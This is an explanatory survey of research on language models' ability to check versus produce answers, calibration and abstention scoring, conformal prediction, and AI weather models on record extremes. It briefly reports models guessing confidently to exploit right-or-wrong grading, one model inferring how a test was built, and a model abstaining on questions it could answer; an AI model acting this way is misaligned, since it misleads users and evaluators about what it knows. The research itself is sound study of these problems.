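Davidson and colleagues distinguish factual, computational and aesthetic gaps. A factual gap is the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it, as when someone can pick a name from a list but can't bring it to mind. A computational gap arises when finding a solution takes more work than checking it. An aesthetic gap is the difference between recognising good work and creating it, as when someone admires Shakespeare but can't write like him. There is no objective score for either of these aesthetic abilities.

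They studied the factual gap because a researcher can control which facts a model is trained on. They invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten sentences expressing each one. They trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion weights on these sentences. After each pass through the data, they asked the models to supply the facts and to judge statements about them, using questions that did not appear in the training data.

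Every model got better at checking answers before it got better at producing them. For a time, a model could judge statements well above chance while supplying almost none of the facts itself. This gap usually closed with further training, although Phi-4 Mini, one of the smaller models, still had one at the end. A developer who watched only the training loss would not have seen the gap open or close.

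The researchers then trained the models further on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly and then levelled off, at a higher point in larger models.

The effect was different when the researchers changed a fact by replacing an answer in all the training sentences. The models learned to produce the new answer and stopped producing the old one, but when asked to check answers, they accepted both. When a fact has changed, a model's own answer can therefore be more reliable than its checks. The new sentences didn't include a statement that the old answer was now wrong, and real texts often omit this too.

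GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, both since superseded, showed a similar pattern with real facts from 2002 to 2024. They could neither produce nor check many older facts, could check but not produce some others, and could do both for many recent ones. The shift from neither to both came at earlier dates for the S&P 500's closing values, which many publications report, than for basketball scores. It was never complete for lottery numbers, which attract little lasting attention.

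GPT-5.4 could give the score of a 2013 basketball game about half the time. When asked to check scores, it accepted 80 per cent of true ones and rejected 88 per cent of false ones. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the score of such a game, and Alice is right. If the model's errors on the two scores are independent, it will accept only Alice's score 70 per cent of the time and only Bob's 2.4 per cent. In the remaining cases it will accept both or neither, so the user can at least tell that it hasn't settled the question.

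Some verdicts came from guesses about the prompt rather than memory of the fact. In one reply about lottery numbers, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that the statement was probably true because statements in such prompts often come from real data. In another, it reasoned that the numbers were probably invented to test it. A verification score can therefore partly reflect a model's guesses about how the researchers designed the test.

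More reasoning did little to improve the checks. Raising GPT-5.4 Mini's reasoning effort from low to medium increased the share of true statements it accepted from 71 to 91 per cent, but also increased the share of false statements it accepted from 46 to 57 per cent. If 10 per cent of the statements were true, about 15 per cent of the accepted ones would be true at either setting.

### Mathematics, code and selecting among answers

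The advantage of checking is clearest when a solution is hard to find but easy to test. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine sets of problems. Verifier gain, the improvement shown in the table above, is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. It was higher for Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than for questions about science, social science and everyday knowledge.

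Lu and colleagues explain this by saying that checking a factual answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it. This seems to conflict with Davidson and colleagues' finding that models can recognise facts they can't recall. The question format probably accounts for much of the difference. Lu and colleagues used multiple-choice knowledge questions, so a model only had to recognise the right option.

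A proof checker, a program that tests each step of a formal proof, doesn't depend on a model's judgement. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* argues that reliable checkers that take few resources to run exist only for formal proofs, running programs and the rules of games. But while a computer can report exactly whether a program passes its tests, somebody has to write the right tests.

Language models are much worse at writing tests than at judging individual programs. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored both tasks with F1, which combines the share of accepted items that are right with the share of right items accepted, and has a maximum of 1. Several models scored between 0.74 and 0.90 when they judged programs directly. But only 19 to 42 per cent of the correct programs passed the sets of tests these models wrote, because the tests often included unstated requirements.

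The researchers discarded every set of tests that rejected a program known to be correct. The remaining tests rejected at most 5 per cent of correct programs, down from between 58 and 92 per cent, but only 5 to 39 per cent of the sets were left. When the researchers instead replaced the expected outputs in the tests with those of a correct program, they got 3.3 to 10.6 times as many usable sets, which still caught 94 per cent of wrong programs. So the models had chosen good inputs for the tests but worked out the wrong outputs. Both remedies need a correct program, which is often what the user is looking for.

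A simpler experiment shows that the difficulty isn't always a lack of knowledge. Chen and colleagues gave models short lists of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". As the models grew from 3 to 72 billion weights, their F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 when they judged words one at a time, but only from 0.26 to 0.48 when they listed all the words that fitted. When they wrote the rule as code, they scored about 0.99, just as GPT-4 had written rules that it couldn't apply itself. These models answered without written reasoning. With reasoning, GPT-5.1 almost eliminated the difference on this kind of task, from 0.259 to 0.008, but it did no better at writing tests for programs.

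When checking answers is easier than producing them, developers can use a checker to improve the model that produces them. They sample many answers to each question, keep those the checker accepts, and train the model on them. This works only if the model answers correctly at least occasionally, since otherwise there are no right answers to keep.

A recent method does without a separate checker or any known answers. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, had three small models from different companies answer each question in turn. Each model saw the earlier answers, and the last one's answer served as the reference. For each earlier model, they calculated how much its own answer helped it predict the reference:

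r = ln p(reference | question, own answer) − ln p(reference | question)

Each of these models then trained on its own answer with a weight of 1/(1 + e^(r/3)), so less helpful answers counted more. The last model trained on the reference itself, and the order of the models changed between rounds. Average accuracy rose by 3.0, 2.2 and 4.3 percentage points on three sets of mathematics problems, and the average gap between checking and producing answers shrank by 26 to 40 per cent.

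The models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, although Feng and colleagues report similar gains with up to 8 billion. The problems had exact answers, and the gains levelled off with repeated training. It's also unclear why the method works. Training on an answer normally makes that answer more likely, so the training weights should most strongly reinforce the answers that agree least with the reference. The paper says that the larger updates push a model towards the group's answer, but the formula alone doesn't imply this.

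### When a model checks its own work

Early attempts to have models correct themselves were discouraging. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2024) reported that reviewing an answer without outside feedback tended to make the models of that time less accurate.

Lu and colleagues found that later models also gained least from checking their own answers, more from checking those of related models and most from checking those of unrelated ones. Models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from checking their own answers. A checker was more likely to accept a wrong solution the more it resembled what the checker would have written. A model that judges competing systems may therefore favour its own answers and those of related models.

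Training for reasoning strengthened this pattern. It made Qwen3 models much better at solving problems and at checking the work of unrelated models, but also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. One reason may be that such models already check themselves as they work, so the remaining errors are mostly ones they can't detect. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 per cent of Qwen3's answers and 73 per cent of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2 per cent for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, though these phrases don't prove that any real checking took place.

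The claim that models can't correct themselves is thus out of date for reasoning models, which may fix some errors before giving an answer. But it hasn't been shown that asking such a model to review its finished answer adds much. This comparison used open models with up to 72 billion weights, so it doesn't show how much today's largest models gain.

Self-checking also failed to repair incomplete answer keys. Chen and colleagues had models propose additional answers and then judge which ones belonged. The revised keys scored only 0.13 to 0.21 on F1, no better than keys written in one attempt. Omissions are hard to find because a missing answer gives the reviewer nothing to check. When the researchers added wrong answers to keys and removed correct ones, models detected the additions six to seven times as often as the removals.

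### Learning to check without learning to produce

Developers also train models specifically as checkers. A reward model gives each answer a score, which developers use to select answers or to train another model. An explicit reward model adds a scoring layer to a language model. An implicit one computes the score from the language model's own probabilities:

score = β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

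Here x is the question, y is the answer, π is the model after training, π_ref is the model before training, and β is a positive constant.

Implicit reward models often do worse on new data. One proposed explanation was that their task is harder, because raising an answer's score also makes the model more likely to produce it. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, proved that this explanation fails, because the score depends on how much an answer's probability has changed, not on how large it is. Suppose training raises the probability of a right answer from one in a trillion to two in a trillion, and leaves a wrong answer at one in a thousand. The right answer now scores 0.69β and the wrong one scores zero, so the model ranks them correctly even though it is still 500 million times as likely to produce the wrong one.

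They proved that a model can score every right answer at least δ above every wrong one even if the total probability of right answers grows by at most a factor of e^(δ/β). They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. After training, an implicit reward model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3 per cent of the time on new networks, compared with 98.0 per cent for an explicit reward model. But the implicit model could not produce a single valid route, even for the networks it had trained on.

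Razin and colleagues trace the weakness of implicit reward models to their sensitivity to exact wording. Training raises the probability these models assign to the words in the preferred answers. Because the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to one, this can lower the probability of other words with the same meaning. An explicit reward model scores an internal representation of the whole answer, which tends to be similar for answers that mean the same thing.

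In one experiment, researchers trained explicit and implicit models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both types ranked the original answers perfectly. When the researchers reworded the answers, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models were right only about 2 per cent of the time. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent, so the training had reversed the implicit models' preferences on the reworded answers.

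Explicit reward models also struggle with material unlike their training data. After training on general conversation, they scored 66.5 per cent on reworded or translated answers, compared with 60.2 per cent for the implicit models. On mathematics and code, the explicit models scored 62.1 per cent and the implicit models 72.0 per cent. When the researchers trained both types on mathematics and tested them on conversation and code, neither did noticeably better than guessing.

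## Measurements of confidence and of declining to answer

A model that gets one question in five wrong can still be useful if its confidence is low on the questions it gets wrong. Researchers can check in several ways whether a model's confidence is lower when it is wrong.

### Measuring calibration

The usual method sorts answers into bins by confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 50 of them it is 90 per cent confident and gets 35 right, which is 70 per cent. On the other 50 it is 60 per cent confident and gets 30 right, which is 60 per cent. Confidence and accuracy differ by 20 points in the first bin and by nothing in the second. The expected calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

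0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 percentage points

A model can have a low error even if its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which answers to trust. For example, a model that is 65 per cent confident in every answer would have an error of zero here, because 65 of the 100 answers are right. Overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin can also cancel out.

The Brier score avoids both problems. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The model in the example scores 0.245, which is worse than the 0.228 it would get by giving 65 per cent confidence every time, even though its more confident answers are right more often. If its 90 per cent confidences were lowered to 70 per cent, it would score 0.225, which is better than 0.228. A model can therefore rank its answers usefully and still score badly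 because its probabilities are too high or too low.

The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that only an honest probability gets the best expected score. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected score for stating p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Only the last term depends on p, and it is zero only when p equals q. Developers can therefore use the score in training to reward a model for accurate probabilities.

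### Three sources of a confidence figure

Multiplying a language model's token probabilities gives the probability of one wording of an answer. A model that divides 80 per cent equally between "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore gives each only 40 per cent, though both are the same answer. One way to avoid this problem is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and take the probability of the option that means "yes". Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, used this method on small open models and notes that the result must be recalibrated on questions with known answers before it can be treated as the probability that the answer is correct.

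Post-training can distort a model's output probabilities. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show good calibration before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and worse calibration afterwards. In four families of open models, Moon found that training on preferences between answers raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by an average of 9.3 percentage points but hardly changed accuracy. Rescaling the scores by a single constant removed most of the difference in calibration.

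Users can also ask a model how confident it is, which doesn't require access to its output probabilities. The small models in Moon's study nearly always gave a confidence close to the maximum. Moon then trained one of them, OLMo 3 7B, to give better figures. Two of the three trained versions gave a confidence of 29 per cent for about 99 per cent of their answers. This made them less overconfident on average, but the figure no longer distinguished good answers from bad ones.

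A third measure of confidence is agreement among repeated samples. The user asks the model the same question several times and checks whether the answers match. This catches answers that vary from one attempt to the next, but not an error that the model makes every time.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model that is 10 per cent sure of an answer would score 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so any chance of being right makes guessing the better choice. Kalai and colleagues argue, separately from their theorem about initial training, that this keeps models guessing after post-training because developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one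 gave partial credit.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. But o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

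Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, and state this rule in the question. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering and zero from abstaining. The expression is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80 per cent sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer, while one that is 70 per cent sure expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should abstain. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.)

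Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some national school exams use them. Telling the model the scoring rule is new, and it allows a single model to guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the problem won't disappear as models learn more or search the web, because some questions have no available answer and accuracy therefore can't reach 100 per cent. They also acknowledge limits to their proposal. People rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, and the scoring doesn't account for partial answers such as "some time in autumn" or distinguish small errors from dangerous ones.

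A more practical objection is that a model may ignore the threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. At t = 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models more cautious, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points.

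Moon then told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. Larger models may do better, since the four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose. But a high abstention rate alone doesn't show that a model is basing its decision to abstain on its chance of being right.

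At least one benchmark penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) ranks models by an index that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so answering raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. When the benchmark launched, only three frontier models scored above zero.

### Error and abstention rates

Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA to four frontier reasoning models, first without mentioning any scoring rule. They then added a consistency check, in which the model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table gives the results as shares of all questions. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a percentage point.

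| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Abstained, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

For Gemini 3 Pro, the check reduced wrong answers by 19 percentage points and right answers by 10. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models. If the scoring deducts a point for each wrong answer, all four score higher with the check.

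Stating the rule helped, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points all four models still scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining every time. Claude Opus 4.5, the most cautious of the four, also abstained on some questions it could have answered correctly. Its accuracy rose from 37 to 46 per cent when the prompt told it always to guess.

These models have all had successors since, which may behave differently. The results still show that one model can know more than another and be less well calibrated. On *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort answered 39 per cent of questions correctly, and Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much smaller model, only 16 per cent. The benchmark's hallucination rate, which is the share of the remaining questions that a model answered wrongly instead of abstaining, was 81 per cent for GPT-5 and 26 per cent for Haiku. GPT-5 was therefore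 wrong on about 49 per cent of all questions and Haiku on about 22 per cent, which gives Haiku the better index, at roughly −6 compared with −10.

Size may still help within a model family. One of Moon's 32-billion-weight models scored above zero under a stated penalty, while all 12 smaller versions scored below zero at t = 0.75. The effect of written reasoning is also unclear, since reasoning models were among both the most and the least cautious in these tests.

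### Forecasting biological experiments

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can judge a hypothesis from incomplete evidence, not just recall facts. It uses published data on how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to grow, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. Each task states a hypothesis, such as "drug D raises the activity of gene G in cell line C", and withholds the experiment that tested it directly. The model receives 2 to 16 results from other experiments, some closely related and some irrelevant, and states the probability that the withheld result supports the hypothesis.

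The researchers balanced the tasks so that half of the hypotheses were supported, which means that answering 50 per cent every time gives a Brier score of 0.25. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Opus 5 scored significantly better than that. But given a random supported hypothesis and a random unsupported one, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the supported one the higher probability about 74 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 about 75 per cent. As in the 100-question example, the models' probabilities were informative as rankings but poorly calibrated.

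Igoe and colleagues call the models underconfident because the models assigned hypotheses lower probabilities than the results justified. But a model that assigns 10 per cent to a hypothesis with a 40 per cent chance of succeeding is also overconfident that the hypothesis will fail.

The balanced design probably explains part of this. In the original drug data, only about 9 per cent of measurements showed a significant effect. Suppose the evidence favours a hypothesis by 9 to 1. If 10 per cent of such hypotheses are normally supported, Bayes's rule gives it a probability of 50 per cent, but if half are, as in a balanced test, the probability is 90 per cent. A model that assumed realistic rates would therefore give probabilities that were too low for this test. When the researchers told models to start from 50 per cent, calibration improved modestly, but the rankings got worse.

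Training had a larger effect. The researchers took an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and rewarded it with

1 − (p − y)²

where p was its stated probability and y was 1 if the withheld experiment supported the hypothesis and 0 if it didn't. This is one minus the Brier score for a single forecast. They trained another version to output a probability directly, using a different proper scoring rule. That version had the best Brier score, 0.177, and ranked supported hypotheses above unsupported ones 82 per cent of the time. The versions that stated a probability in words had the lowest calibration error, about 3 percentage points compared with 7. Writing out reasoning first gave no further gain after training.

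The researchers then trained the model that outputs probabilities directly on two of the three fields and tested it on the third. It stayed calibrated but lost much of its ability to distinguish more likely hypotheses from less likely ones. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that it may have stayed calibrated because half the hypotheses in every field were supported. A model with no information about a new field can be calibrated by assigning probabilities near 50 per cent, but only if half the hypotheses in that field are supported.

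Even the trained models could misjudge individual results. When the researchers revealed the evidence one item at a time, the version with the best Brier score changed its estimates, measured in log-odds, by more than twice as much as the outcomes justified. Before training, Qwen3 without written reasoning changed its estimates by about eight times as much as the outcomes justified.

The trained model also helped choose which experiment to look at next. A program used it to estimate how much each available experiment would reduce uncertainty, then chose the one with the largest estimated reduction. The first experiment chosen this way gave about 2.5 times as much information as the one chosen by the best frontier model. But the researchers measured information with one of their own trained models, which may favour choices based on similar estimates. On a second measure, how quickly belief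 in the right conclusion grew, the program was only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5. When the researchers asked a trained model to pick an experiment directly, it did no better than the other models.

These forecasts also concern only the recorded results of past experiments. "Unsupported" usually meant that the withheld experiment found no clear effect, which could happen even if the hypothesis was true.

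### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system can also abstain because an input looks unlike its training data, whatever its confidence. This matters because confidence can approach 100 per cent far from the data, as it does in ReLU classifiers. A simple detector works as follows:

1. Describe each training input by a list of numbers, such as a flat's size and the average price in its district. For a photograph, developers often use values from one of the network's last layers.
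2. Hold back some ordinary inputs and measure the distance from each to its nearest neighbour in the training data.
3. Set a cut-off that 95 per cent of these distances fall below.
4. Measure the same distance for a new input, and abstain or call in a person if it exceeds the cut-off.

The detector would flag the 600-square-metre villa. It could also flag a large flat in a cheap district, because no training example is close to it in both size and district price. But someone has to choose how to weigh size against district price, and a different choice could make the same flat look ordinary. Comparing inputs by a network's internal values raises a similar problem, because two inputs look alike if they differ only in something the network learned to ignore.

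The cut-off also produces false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar and the detector catches 90 of them, it will also flag about 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so only about 15 per cent of its alarms are real.

An input's distance from the training data is a poor guide to error. The frost classifier was right at 40 degrees despite having no data there. But a question about an obscure person's birthday can have the same form as one about Einstein's, so a detector based on wording may not flag it even though the answer was not in the training data.

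### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s, replaces a single answer with a range or set that contains the truth at a chosen rate. It works with any model. To get 90 per cent coverage for the house-price model, a developer can proceed like this:

1. Hold back 99 flats with known prices.
2. Have the finished model predict each price, and record the size of its error.
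3. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest, say 40,000 euros.
4. For a new flat, report the predicted price plus or minus 40,000 euros.

A prediction of 300,000 euros becomes a range from 260,000 to 340,000. With n held-back cases and a permitted failure rate α, the developer takes the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee is

P(true value lies in the range) ≥ 1 − α

The proof is a counting argument. If the new flat and the 99 recorded flats came from the same source in random order, the error on the new flat is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 90 in 100 chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the range contains the true price. This holds even for a bad model, though its ranges will be wider.

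For questions with a list of possible answers, the method returns every answer whose score passes a cut-off chosen in the same way. The system can abstain if the method returns more than one answer.

The proof requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally probable. Extrapolation breaks this condition. For example, suppose the ReLU network that learned x² from inputs between −3 and 3 is tested on 99 held-back cases, and the 90th smallest error is 0.1. At x = 10, the network predicts about 51, so the reported range is 50.9 to 51.1, but the true value is 100. The range is as narrow as it was for inputs between −3 and 3, although the 90 per cent guarantee no longer holds.

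Developers can correct for some shifts by giving more weight to held-back cases that resemble the new ones. If large flats are twice as common in use as in the held-back data, each large flat counts double. But weighting cannot help at x = 10, because no held-back cases are near it.

A related test by Moon shows how much the source of the calibration data matters. Moon recalibrated the models' judgements of their own answers on one set of questions. A program, rather than the models, then applied the threshold and released only the answers above it. When calibrated on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, with a threshold of 75 per cent, the program released 29 per cent of the answers to PopQA, whose questions Moon had drawn equally from popular and obscure subjects. It scored worse than it would have by abstaining every time. Calibrating on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA made the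 program too cautious instead. Like conformal prediction, the method relied on the assumption that old and new questions are alike.

### Calibrated on average, overconfident where it matters

Even when the data are exchangeable, both calibration and conformal coverage are averages. Suppose a benchmark has 900 familiar questions and 100 unfamiliar ones, and a model is 80 per cent confident in every answer. It gets 765 of the familiar questions right (85 per cent) and 35 of the unfamiliar ones (35 per cent). Its overall accuracy is therefore 80 per cent and its measured calibration error is zero, although it is overconfident by 45 percentage points on the unfamiliar questions. If half the questions in use are unfamiliar, its accuracy drops to 60 per cent while its confidence stays at 80 per cent.

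The cases a system acts on can be just as unrepresentative. In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite play a chess variant in which each player can secretly make another piece royal, and wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. It made 62 captures of pieces it had considered at least 50 per cent likely to be royal, and it was right once. Its Brier score on captures was worse than if it had spread the probability evenly over the opponent's pieces, and these 62 captures accounted for about 99 per cent of the difference.

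This is an extreme case. The model ranked worst for calibration in a 15-model benchmark that Joshi cites, and pieces that are easy to capture are less likely to be the hidden royal one. But a company makes a similar selection if it lets a model act alone whenever the model is confident enough, and a calibration score averaged over all the model's answers wouldn't reveal the problem.

Developers can reduce the risk by measuring calibration and coverage separately for each important group of cases, such as each hospital or each type of question. They need enough cases with known outcomes in every group, and someone has to identify the groups beforehand. If nobody has labelled a kind of input yet, developers cannot measure the model's accuracy on it and compare that with the model's confidence.

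## Records of forecasting and medical systems in use

Weather forecasters find out within days or weeks whether they were right, so they have better records of a learning system's errors than people in most other fields. They now use two kinds of model. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move. An AI weather model is a neural network that takes in the present state of the atmosphere and outputs the state some hours later, then takes that output as its next input to forecast further ahead. Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

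AI weather models match or beat physics-based ones on average and run thousands of times faster. Their forecasts depend on the assumption that relationships found in several decades of past weather will continue to hold. This assumption is least certain for events stronger than any in the training data. Such events are rare, so evidence about them accumulates slowly and they hardly affect average scores. Meteorological centres put AI models into operation before researchers had systematically tested them on record-breaking weather.

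### Removing strong cyclones from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) deliberately created such a gap in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They used FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that takes little enough computing to retrain many times. They took the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 and removed every snapshot in which sea-level pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. Stronger cyclones have lower central pressure, so this removed roughly the storms in Categories 3 to 5 on the five-category scale. The removed snapshots made up a quarter of the data. For comparison, they made a training set of the same size by keeping every strong storm and discarding other snapshots at random. They trained five networks on each set and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

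The networks trained on strong storms forecast the cyclones' growth fairly well, though the predicted storms were somewhat too weak. The networks trained without strong storms predicted that a cyclone would strengthen until its pressure neared 988 hPa, then grow much more slowly. The forecast pressure barely fell below 980 hPa, while the real storms went below 970. When a forecast started from a storm stronger than any in their training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken. Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 kilometres an hour in a day in 2023, but every forecast from these networks began with the storm weakening, and nothing in the output suggested an error.

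The same networks did about as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong ones, so the usual scores would not have revealed the problem. Their training data still included storms with very low pressure outside the tropics, but experience of these did not help with the tropical ones. Storms outside the tropics get their energy mainly from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get it from the heat that condensing water releases.

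Training on strong storms from another ocean did help. The researchers trained more networks after removing strong storms only from the western Pacific or only from the North Atlantic. These networks forecast that every test storm in the affected ocean would strengthen, and they forecast pressures well below 970 hPa for many of them. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, they did about as well as networks trained on all the data. Whether a storm fell outside the training range therefore depended more on its type than on its location or the value of a single variable.

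This experiment tested only one model. The models that forecasters use were trained on data that includes Category 5 storms, but the experiment suggests how they might fail on a storm stronger than any in that data. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same weakness because they learn in a similar way, but did not test them.

### Local records

The rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024 was about twice the highest amount in the training data for that region. In a later study, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and three other researchers found that Google DeepMind's GraphCast forecast it accurately eight days ahead. FuXi, another AI model, forecast the storm but underestimated the rain. The researchers think GraphCast succeeded because it had learned from comparable or stronger storms in other regions, which they call translocation.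 They found no evidence that it had extrapolated from weaker storms. This agrees with the cyclone experiment, though one storm isn't enough to establish how often translocation works.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, counted a heat record whenever the temperature in a grid cell exceeded every ERA5 value for that cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. They defined cold and wind records in the same way. For 2020, they found 162,751 heat records on land, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Even the heat records made up fewer than one in 1,000 of the cases, so average scores are a poor measure of performance on them.

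Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather, with HRES, a single high-resolution run of the physics-based model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Over all cases, the AI models mostly had smaller errors. But HRES did better on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly every lead time, and by the most for forecasts a few days ahead. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang's team takes this as a sign of a soft cap on the models' predictions near the most extreme value in their training data.

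Judging forecasts only on days when a record fell can reward exaggeration, a problem called the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose certain conditions lead to 42 degrees half the time and 36 degrees otherwise. Always predicting the mean, 39, gives an average squared error of 9. Always predicting 42 doubles that to 18, but has no error on the days that reach 42. The AI models in this comparison produce something close to a mean, because their developers trained them to minimise squared or absolute error. A mean also falls further short the more extreme the outcome is, so errors that grow with the margin don't prove that there is a cap.

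Zhang and colleagues recognised the dilemma and ran other tests, including one that counted false alarms as well as misses. HRES still came out ahead. But *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with three AI models on data from 2022 and found that the ranking depended on the score. HRES tended to do best when only observed records counted, while the AI models generally did better on scores that also penalised false alarms. The AI models' errors were mostly misses, while those of HRES were mostly false alarms. Neither type of score is neutral, because the first ignores false alarms and one score of the second type penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size.

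Researchers can avoid comparing a mean with a single run by using ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles from Google, GenCast and FGN (also called WeatherNext 2), with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. Three days ahead, FGN's Brier score for record heat was 24 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21 per cent better. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45 per cent of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for FGN. Weather station data gave similar results.

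Wessel and colleagues say that HRES did well on records in earlier studies because a single run isn't pulled towards the mean, but this can't be the whole explanation. In the example above, forecasting 36 or 42 at random would give an average squared error of 18 on the record days, twice that of the mean. To beat the mean on those days, a single run has to predict the hotter outcome more often than the cooler one. HRES did tend to be hotter, with forecasts above the average of the physics-based ensemble for more than 80 per cent of the records. It may have contained useful information about those days, or it may predict extremes too often, as its false alarms suggest.

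Statistical adjustment also changes how AI and physics-based weather models compare. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) converted single forecasts from both kinds of model into probabilities and corrected their biases. AI models then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes, including records, in most settings. But the method fits its corrections to the same data it uses for scoring, so it measures how much information a forecaster could extract from a model's forecasts, not how informative they are without adjustment.

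In these studies, the single-forecast AI models often missed records, but this doesn't show that AI models in general can't predict record heat. A temperature that is new to London may be ordinary in Madrid, so a local record can still fall inside the training range of a global model. The evidence from ensembles covers only heat in one year, so it doesn't settle whether they can predict record cold or wind.

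### Where a cyclone goes and how strong it gets

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, October 2026) compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in an evaluation of 178 tropical cyclones. It used each model's predicted positions to map where a storm was likely to be, then checked how much probability the map gave to the storm's actual position. Of the 41 storms from 2025 that qualified for scoring, FGN did better than the physics-based ensemble on about 90 per cent, and GenCast on 78 per cent. In a separate comparison on 106 storms from 2021–2023, an earlier version of GenCast did better than the physics-based ensemble on 68 per cent.

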